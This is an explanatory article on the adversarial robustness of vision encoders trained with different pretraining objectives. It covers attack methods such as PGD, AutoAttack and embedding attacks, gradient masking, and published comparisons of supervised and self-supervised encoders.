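# Adversarial robustness of vision encoders trained with different pretraining objectives

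## Which encoders are compared, and how is each trained?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its input to make it fail. The standard example comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. An image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, choosing the direction of each shift to increase the classifier's error. The new picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

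Most vision systems now have two parts. The first is a vision encoder, also called a backbone, which is a network that maps an image to a list of numbers describing its content. The second is a smaller network (a "head") or a language model, which turns those numbers into a label, a set of object outlines or a sentence. The encoder's output, called the embedding, may be one vector for the whole image or one for each patch of it. Nearly all current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches and combine information across the patches over many layers. An image of 336 × 336 pixels cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels gives 576 patch vectors. Many older encoders are convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which slide small filters across the image.

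Training an encoder is expensive, so developers usually download one that is already trained, called a checkpoint, and build on it. *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, a December 2025 survey by Xiao, covers more than 70 vision-language models and lists twelve under the CLIP family of encoders and seventeen under the SigLIP family. The same encoder can be reused in several products. IBM's model for searching document pages, described in *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), takes its encoder from another IBM model, and that encoder is a SigLIP 2 network. Robotics researchers also reuse checkpoints. The baselines in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) include robot policies that run on a frozen DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

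A weakness in an encoder can also expose the systems built on it. An attacker can download the encoder's checkpoint, compute a change to an image that moves its embedding a long way, and submit the changed image to any system that uses the checkpoint. If the developer kept the encoder frozen, the attacker's copy is identical to the deployed one. Further training makes the copies differ, so an image prepared on one may work less well on the other.

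### The pretraining objectives

A pretraining objective is the loss an encoder is trained to minimise before it is adapted to a task. It determines which differences between images the embedding must reflect and which it can leave out. None of the standard losses below has a term for image changes chosen by an attacker.

**Labels.** In supervised training the encoder feeds a classifier, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the label y that a person gave the image x:

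L = −log p(y | x)

The loss is small when the classifier puts most of its probability on the right class. After training, developers discard the final layer and keep the rest as an encoder.

**Images matched to text.** CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. Take a batch of B pairs, with image embeddings zᵢ and text embeddings wᵢ, all scaled to length one. The loss is

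L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ { log( exp(zᵢ·wᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·wⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(wᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(wᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ) }

The first term measures how well the model identifies which of the B texts belongs to a given image. The second measures how well it identifies which of the B images belongs to a given text. Training also adjusts the temperature τ, which controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. Contrastive learning uses losses like this, which pull matching embeddings together and push the others apart.

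Google's SigLIP replaces the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question about every possible pair:

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( sᵢⱼ (t zᵢ·wⱼ + b) )

Here σ is the logistic function, sᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and t and b are a learned scale and offset. Each pair has its own term, so the loss no longer needs a sum over the whole batch in its denominator, and training depends less on very large batches.

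**Writing captions.** A captioning encoder has no text encoder beside it. A decoder reads the image features f(x) and predicts the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

L = −(1/|y|) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | f(x), y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

A decoder can often predict the next word of a caption from the words before it, without using the image. To counter this, CapPa, a captioning encoder from 2023, adds a second task in which the decoder gets no earlier words and must predict the whole caption in parallel. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of CapPa with a weight of 0.25 on the next-word loss and 0.75 on the parallel loss. The decoder in Apple's AIMv2 generates image patches as well as text, so only part of its loss is a captioning loss. OpenVision 2 drops the contrastive half of its predecessor's training and keeps the captioning half.

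**Comparing views of one image.** Self-supervised methods use neither labels nor text. SimCLR makes two altered copies ("views") of each picture by random cropping, colour changes and blurring, and applies a contrastive loss to their embeddings:

L = −log( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) )

In this formula, z⁺ is the embedding of the other view of the same picture, sim is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over every other view in the batch. MoCo v3 uses the same kind of loss but takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It also adds a small prediction network, which *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares to the one in BYOL.

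**Self-distillation.** BYOL does without the pushing apart. A "student" network sees one view and tries to predict what a "teacher" network outputs for the other, with the loss

L = 2 − 2 cos(q, z′)

where q is the student's prediction and z′ the teacher's embedding. The teacher is a running average of the student: after each step its weights become λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ, with λ close to one. A network that gave every image the same embedding would score perfectly on this loss. In practice the asymmetry between the two branches prevents that collapse.

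DINO follows the same plan but compares the teacher's and student's probability distributions, using the cross-entropy −Σ pₜ log pₛ. It also trains the student to match its output on small crops to the teacher's output on a larger area of the image. DINOv2 adds two loss terms. The first trains the student to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. The second, with a weight of only 0.1, spreads the embeddings apart. DINOv2 is therefore partly a masked-image method, although people usually classify it as self-distillation.

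**Filling in hidden patches.** Masked image modelling normally needs only one view. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides 75% of the patches, runs the encoder on the remaining quarter, and has a small decoder reconstruct the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the set M of hidden patches:

L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

BEiT hides about 40% of an image's patches and predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The codes come from a separate, previously trained tokenizer with a vocabulary of 8,192 entries, so the loss is again a cross-entropy. Neither predicting codes nor predicting pixels explicitly trains the encoder to give two versions of one picture similar embeddings, as SimCLR, BYOL and DINO all do. This is a reason to expect the two groups to behave differently under attack, but it doesn't settle which should be more robust.

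### Public checkpoints are not a controlled experiment

The table lists one well-known model for each objective. Sizes count distinct images or pairs, except for SigLIP 2, whose figure counts every sample seen in training, including repeats.

| Objective | Model | Data source | Data size | Usual architecture | Resolution (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on labels | Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k with labels | 1.28 million images | Convolutional, 23.5 million parameters | 224 |
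| Image–text contrastive | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web image–text pairs (WIT) | 400 million pairs | ViT, 304 million | 224 or 336 |
| Image–text sigmoid, with added losses | SigLIP 2 So400m | Multilingual web pairs (WebLI) | 40 billion samples | ViT, 400 million | 256 to 512 |
| Captioning | CapPa | English part of WebLI | 1 billion pairs | ViT-B or ViT-L | 224 |
| Image-only contrastive | MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k without labels | 1.28 million images | ResNet-50 or ViT | 224 |
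| Self-distillation, with masked patches | DINOv2 | Curated web images | 142 million images | ViT, up to 1.1 billion | 224, then 518 |
| Masked, pixel targets | MAE | ImageNet-1k without labels | 1.28 million images | ViT-B to ViT-H | 224 |
| Masked, token targets | BEiT | ImageNet-1k without labels | 1.28 million images | ViT-B or ViT-L | 224 |

If DINOv2 proves harder to attack than MAE in a test, the cause could be its different objective, but it could also be that DINOv2 was trained on about 110 times as many images, that those images came from a different source, or that it finished training at a higher resolution. For BEiT, the table's figure of 1.28 million images understates the data behind it, because its tokenizer came from OpenAI's DALL-E project, which trained on some 250 million images.

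Resolution changes the attacker's problem as well as the encoder. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values the attacker can adjust, while one of 518 × 518 has 804,972. Limiting the change to each value does not offset this increase.

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem when they compared encoders' unattacked performance in *Battle of the Backbones*. They judged a precise like-for-like comparison of public checkpoints infeasible because developers had trained them with different data and architectures and tuned them to different degrees. Supervised convolutional networks beat the alternatives on most tasks, but they had often been trained on larger datasets. When the comparison held dataset size equal, the self-supervised encoders did better than their supervised counterparts.

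One way to limit differences other than the pretraining objective is to pick existing checkpoints that resemble each other, as Çağatan and colleagues did with seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50 networks trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, and only the supervised one used the labels. This removes the largest differences, but augmentations, batch sizes and training length still vary between the methods' official releases. The encoders also have unequal accuracy on clean images before any attack. SimCLR reaches 68.9%, while the supervised network reaches 76.1%. The comparison is also limited to ResNet-50, which is no longer the architecture that most systems use.

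Brown and colleagues instead trained a 0.4-billion-parameter ViT from scratch with each of four objectives (CLIP-style contrastive learning, DINOv2-style self-supervision, plain captioning and CapPa), using the same pool of images and equal compute. They then fitted a linear classifier to each frozen encoder and separately trained each encoder further inside a multimodal language model with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone.

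| Objective | ImageNet accuracy, frozen encoder | Average score on visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style contrastive | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Plain captioning | 72.0% | 48.3% |
| CapPa | 69.6% | 47.2% |
| DINOv2-style | 61.5% | 49.3% |

The objective with the lowest ImageNet accuracy scored highest on visual question answering, though its lead was small compared with the 11.5 points between the highest and lowest ImageNet accuracies. So even with data, architecture and compute fixed, the ranking of objectives depends on the measure, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance on other measures. Robustness is another such measure, but Brown and colleagues did not test it. Their runs also differed in more than the objective. The contrastive run used batches of 32,768 examples with one crop of each image, while the DINOv2-style run used batches of 3,072 with ten crops. Some of these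 settings are hard to separate from the objective, since a contrastive loss draws its negative examples from the batch and a self-distillation loss needs several views of each image.

### Encoders in use in 2026

SigLIP 2 was the usual reference point for systems that combine images and text. A September 2026 university lecture by Xia and Liu, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, presents it as the frontier version of the idea that CLIP began. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the official SigLIP 2 checkpoints and trains them further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 uses a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that this encoder stays frozen while the language model trains. Among encoders that learn from images alone, DINOv2 remained common, alongside its 2025 successor, DINOv3, which scales to seven billion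 parameters.

Some developers have moved away from shared checkpoints. Moonshot trains Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. Brown and colleagues also list models, including Gemma 4, that have no encoder and pass image patches straight to the language model. However, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies vision encoders of 550 million and 150 million parameters, so the Gemma 4 family appears to include both designs. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder but later gave Inkling 2 Small one with 292 million parameters.

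Newer encoders also combine objectives that earlier ones used separately. According to Xiao, SigLIP 2 is trained with the sigmoid loss and a captioning decoder, and a second stage adds self-distillation and masked prediction. *TIPSv2* (2026) combines an image–text contrastive loss with self-distillation and masked patches. A robustness test of SigLIP 2 therefore measures the combined effect of four kinds of loss, and its result alone cannot show whether image–text matching makes an encoder more or less robust.

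## How is worst-case robustness measured in an encoder?

To test an encoder under attack, a researcher first has to decide what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as a success. These rules make up the threat model. For images, the usual rule limits how far each pixel value may move. If x is an image with values between 0 and 1, and δ is the change, the attacker must keep

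‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255 the attacker may raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to four of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. Some tests instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ₂ norm), which allows large changes to a few pixels.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote a model's average loss against such an attacker as

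ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the loss and E is the average over labelled images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed δ.

Nobody can check every allowed δ. At 4/255 each value has up to nine possible settings, so a 224 × 224 image has up to 9 to the power of 150,528 allowed versions. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial image exists, and a better attack may find one, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*.

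The standard assumption is that the attacker has the model's weights, which researchers call the white-box setting. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this assumption because a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

### Why noise and blur are a different test

Average-case tests change images without an attacker. Researchers add noise, blur the images or change their style, then average the accuracy over the types and strengths of change. This average is a poor measure of worst-case robustness. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

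The gap between worst-case and random changes is especially wide for images because they have many values. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker sets each δᵢ to ε with the same sign as gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical effect is about ε √(Σgᵢ²). If all 150,528 entries of g had the same size, the attacker's change would be √150,528, or about 388, times as effective as random noise at the same budget.

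In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on a small DINOv2 encoder with a classifier trained on top. Accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after JPEG compression, 94.5% after blurring and 0.0% under a white-box attack. The attack changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, which is hard to see.

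Average-case tests can still be hard to pass. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on nine ordinary kinds of edit and judged them generally not robust. Glass blur, for instance, cut the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. That loss is much smaller than the near-total failure an attacker can cause.

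### Projected gradient descent

The panda that a classifier took for a gibbon came from the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This single step works well only if the loss is close to linear around the image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

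One run goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image, compute the loss for the correct label, and backpropagate to get the gradient for each pixel value.
3. Move each value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit and keeps all values between 0 and 1.
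5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, often between 20 and 100.

If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 4 and α = 1 on the same scale, it cannot rise above 104 no matter how many times the gradient points upwards.

The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images from the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

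In practice PGD can fail badly, for reasons that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced to its settings. One is the fixed step size, which has a strong influence on the result. The other is the cross-entropy loss. If zᵢ is the model's score for class i (its logit) and pᵢ the resulting probability, the gradient is

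∇ₓL = (pᵧ − 1) ∇ₓzᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, pᵧ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then close to 0, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions, so PGD stops working even though the model is no more robust. The same problem could affect a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which divides its similarities by a small temperature before computing probabilities.

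### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer to these failures. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it poorly:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that picks its own step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best image so far.
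- APGD with a targeted loss aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Its loss divides one difference between logits by another, so rescaling the logits has no effect.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

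AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models without random components, taken from published papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

### Universal perturbations

PGD and AutoAttack compute a separate change for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single change, δ, that an attacker adds to every image in a dataset to cause as many errors as possible. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, describes several ways to make one. The earliest method computes a change that pushes each image over a decision boundary and combines these changes into one pattern. L4A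 distorts the encoder's first layers, because fine-tuning alters them least. Fast Feature Fool uses no images and looks for a pattern that maximizes the network's internal activations.

Universal perturbations are easy to reuse and often work on other models, but they are a weak measure of worst-case robustness. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each image could always choose the universal one, so the best attack on individual images does at least as much damage. An encoder that withstands universal perturbations may still fail completely under PGD.

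### Attacking the embedding directly

The attacks so far need a classifier, but an encoder has no classes of its own. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, therefore attacked the embedding:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the encoder. The attacker needs no labels and doesn't have to know what the encoder will be used for. PGD can solve this problem too, by moving the pixels in the direction that lowers the similarity. A small random start is useful here, since the similarity is at its maximum when the two embeddings are identical, and the gradient at a maximum is zero.

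A fall in cosine similarity is hard to compare between encoders because in some encoders all embeddings share a large common component, so even unrelated photographs have a high similarity. In such an encoder, a fall from 1 to 0.8 might mean that the embedding no longer contains any information about what was in the picture. Pulfer and colleagues therefore subtract the average embedding of a set of images before they compute the similarity.

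A researcher still has to put a classifier or another system on top of the encoder to find out whether the movement matters. Pulfer and colleagues did this with the small DINOv2 encoder, and the result depended on whether they attacked its patch vectors or its whole-image vector (the class token).

| Attack on the DINOv2 encoder | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
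| Embedding attack on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Embedding attack on the patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Attack aimed at the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Attack aimed at the segmentation system | 40.6% | 9.2% |

Embedding attacks reduced performance on both classification and segmentation, while the attack aimed at segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%. But an embedding attack can move an image's embedding a long way without crossing a class boundary. The attack on the class token left accuracy at 7.9%, which would have suggested slight robustness if the researchers had not also attacked the classifier and reduced accuracy to zero.

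### Three ways to get a prediction

The part that turns an embedding into a label also affects the result, and researchers use three main methods.

In zero-shot classification, the researcher writes a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose prompt has the embedding closest to that of the image:

ŷ = argmax over c of cos( f(x), g(t_c) )

where g is the text encoder and t_c the prompt for class c. This tests the pair of encoders exactly as pretraining left them, but the class boundaries depend on how the researcher words the prompts. It also requires a text encoder, which MAE and DINOv2 don't have.

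A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and learns a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class from labelled images:

ŷ = argmax over c of ( w_c·f(x) + b_c )

For any rival class k, the distance from the embedding to the boundary is the difference between the scores for classes c and k divided by ‖w_c − w_k‖. An attack succeeds if a change within the budget can move the embedding that far toward the boundary. Robustness measured with a linear probe therefore depends on both how sensitive the features are to the pixels and where the probe puts its boundaries. Linear probes also suit some encoders better than others. Çağatan and colleagues note that MAE does relatively poorly with a linear probe and that its developers improved its results with partial fine-tuning, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

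Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the tested network is partly a product of supervised training on the new task. The more the weights change, the less the network's robustness reflects the pretraining objective.

Fine-tuning also complicates the choice of attack. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images with public checkpoints and tested them on fine-tuned versions, using a ten-class dataset on which guessing would give 10% accuracy. Under an embedding attack, accuracy was 0.2% with a frozen DINOv2, 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning (which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights in place), and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. The perturbations no longer transferred to the fully fine-tuned encoder, but that doesn't make it robust, because an attacker with the new weights could compute fresh ones.

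### How the metric can reverse a ranking

Papers can rank the same encoders differently from the same data if one uses robust accuracy and another uses the relative drop in accuracy. Suppose an attack cuts encoder A's accuracy from 80% to 20% and encoder B's from 60% to 18%. A ranks first by robust accuracy, but B ranks first by relative drop because it lost 70% of its original accuracy, while A lost 75%.

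Robust accuracy matters most to someone running the system under attack. Relative drop adjusts for differences in clean accuracy, which helps when one encoder is better at the task. However, a bad model can also have a low relative drop. A classifier that gives every ImageNet picture the same label is right 0.1% of the time and has a relative drop of zero. Reports of relative drop should therefore include clean and robust accuracy.

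Averaging over several attacks can also reverse a ranking. The table below compares two CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's evaluation at a budget of 8/255. The average is the mean of the four attack columns.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | Average of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
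| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 48.8% | 26.9% |

Wang and Zhang's model is 17 points worse against the best attack on each image, although it looks slightly better on the average across attacks. Two of the attacks happened to work badly on it, which raised its average. The worst-case result matters more because an attacker would not choose an attack at random. The AutoAttack figure is lower than the result of any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

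Very small budgets can also reveal real differences between encoders that are both easy to fool. If the typical image fails at 0.3/255 with one encoder and at 0.6/255 with another, the second will be much more accurate at 0.5/255, but both will probably have close to zero accuracy at 4/255. Çağatan and colleagues list FGSM and PGD attacks with budgets of 0.25 and 1, which must be in units of 1/255, since a budget of 1 on the full scale would let the attacker replace the whole image. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change of 0.25/255, because the format can't record changes that small. Budgets this small are one source of the dispute over whether self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones.

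### Gradient masking

A model can also look robust because attacks that follow its gradients fail to find adversarial images that do exist. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

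They identified three causes and a way around each. Some models contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker can run that step normally and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. In other models the output depends on random choices, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many. The third cause is a very long computation, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid the long computation by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

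Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does better than PGD.
- An attack that uses no gradients does better than one that does.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that PGD missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

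Croce and Hein's results include a clear example of the second sign. A CIFAR-10 model with 93.5% clean accuracy kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 35.8% under the gradient-free Square Attack. APGD with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

Masking can occur without these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample that passed all five checks even though masking was the main source of its apparent robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend further tests, such as doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves, and trying adversarial images made on a similar model. Above all, they recommend an adaptive attack designed for the particular model.

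An adaptive attack can reduce a model's robust accuracy below the AutoAttack estimate. MeanSparse, which is on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, adds an operation to a model after adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. APGD with BPDA reduced that to 73.10%, behind a model at 73.71%.

### What counts as meaningful robustness

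Croce and colleagues set the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Perturbations within these budgets should not change an image's correct label. A reasonable standard for an encoder is then robust accuracy far above chance on ImageNet-scale images, under AutoAttack or an attack adapted to the model, with a minimum budget of 2/255 to 4/255. The lower end is lenient because it is half the leaderboard's ImageNet budget.

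Chance accuracy depends on the number of classes. It is 0.1% on the full ImageNet task and 10% on a ten-class subset, so a robust accuracy of 12% is far above chance on the full task but barely above it on the subset. Staying well above chance under attack is difficult but possible. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet model whose accuracy fell from 63.4% on clean images to 27.6% under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255.

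AutoAttack alone is not enough for some models. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because no standard attack tests them reliably. Only an adapted attack can meet the standard for them. Withstanding such an attack would still not make a system secure, since a real attacker may rotate an image or put a sticker on an object. But Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threat models.

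## Are self-supervised encoders more robust than supervised ones?

Three studies compared the robustness of supervised and self-supervised encoders under attack, and they disagree. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues found that encoders trained with an image-only contrastive loss were less robust than supervised ones. In 2023, *Battle of the Backbones* found that supervised encoders scored lowest on every architecture where it also tested a self-supervised one. In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues reported that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers fine-tuned the encoder before attacking it and whether they averaged results from weak and strong attacks together.

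### Matched runs on small images

The best-controlled experiment comes from Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. Every network trained for 1,000 passes through the data with almost the same augmentations, and each score is an average over five runs.

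The networks differed mainly in their loss. One used cross-entropy on labels, and another used SimCLR's contrastive loss without labels. A third used supervised contrastive learning, whose loss is similar to SimCLR's but uses labels to pull together all images of a class and push apart only images of different classes.

| Dataset | Training loss | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Relative drop under AutoAttack |
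|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 68.9% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 87% |

SimCLR was the least robust on both datasets under every attack tested, including versions of PGD that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. But the differences between the three training objectives are small compared with the accuracy lost under all three. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR, every network lost at least three quarters of its accuracy. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced both a supervised and a self-supervised CIFAR-10 network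 to 0.0% accuracy.

The same pattern appeared in video. Gupta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise actions in the UCF101 dataset, once with labels and twice with contrastive methods. The better contrastive version was much more accurate than the supervised network on clean clips (75.5% against 59.4%), but AutoAttack at 1/255 cut its accuracy to 4.0% and the supervised network's to 12.6%.

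### Frozen ImageNet checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues then attacked public ImageNet checkpoints, for which they could match the architecture but not the training. The checkpoints included SwAV, which sorts images into clusters during training and learns to predict the cluster of one view of an image from another. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Architecture | Pretraining | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
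|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.7% | 16.2% | 28.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 17.3% | 32.6% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 81.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 27.9% | 39.9% | 2.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.0% | 51.5% | 58.0% | 14.1% |

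These results support a claim about contrastive learning, not about self-supervision in general. BYOL and DINO are self-supervised but not contrastive, because their losses have no term that pushes embeddings apart. BYOL beat the supervised ResNet-50 under every attack, and DINO beat the supervised ViT under AutoAttack at 0.25/255. Under PGD at 1/255, however, DINO had about half the accuracy of the supervised ViT, so which of the two is more robust depends on the perturbation budget or the attack.

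### Averages over 34 attacks

Çağatan and colleagues put linear classifiers on their eight frozen ResNet-50s and attacked them on ImageNet. Besides the methods above, they included Barlow Twins and VICReg, which train the dimensions of an embedding to be uncorrelated. They ran many more kinds of attack than Gupta and colleagues. Their supplement has scores for 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal perturbations.

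| ResNet-50 | Clean | Mean of 18 per-image attacks | Mean of 16 universal attacks | Mean of all 34 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 32.1% | 53% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 55% |
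| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 57% |

In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet results, self-supervised models were not always more robust than supervised ones. The word "generally" in their abstract is therefore closer to the evidence than "consistently" in their introduction. DINO had the same relative drop in accuracy as the supervised network, and SwAV had a larger one. SimCLR had a smaller relative drop but was less accurate under attack because its clean accuracy was lower. On the per-image attacks alone, the supervised network beat DINO, SwAV and SimCLR by 3.5 to 4.8 points and lost to the other four by 1.5 to 2.7 points.

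The averages also include attacks that barely work. Changing a single pixel lowered the supervised network's accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.3%, and TAP, an attack designed to make perturbations that transfer between models, lowered SwAV's only from 75.3% to 75.1%. An encoder can therefore move up this ranking by resisting attacks that no serious attacker would choose. Another attack, EADEN, reduced all eight networks to 0.0%, but it looks for the smallest change that works instead of keeping to a fixed limit, so its zeros don't measure robustness at any particular limit.

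### Same encoders, similar single-step scores

The two studies are directly comparable where they used the same attack. Their FGSM scores are nearly identical, which confirms that the perturbation budgets in Çağatan and colleagues' supplement are in units of 1/255.

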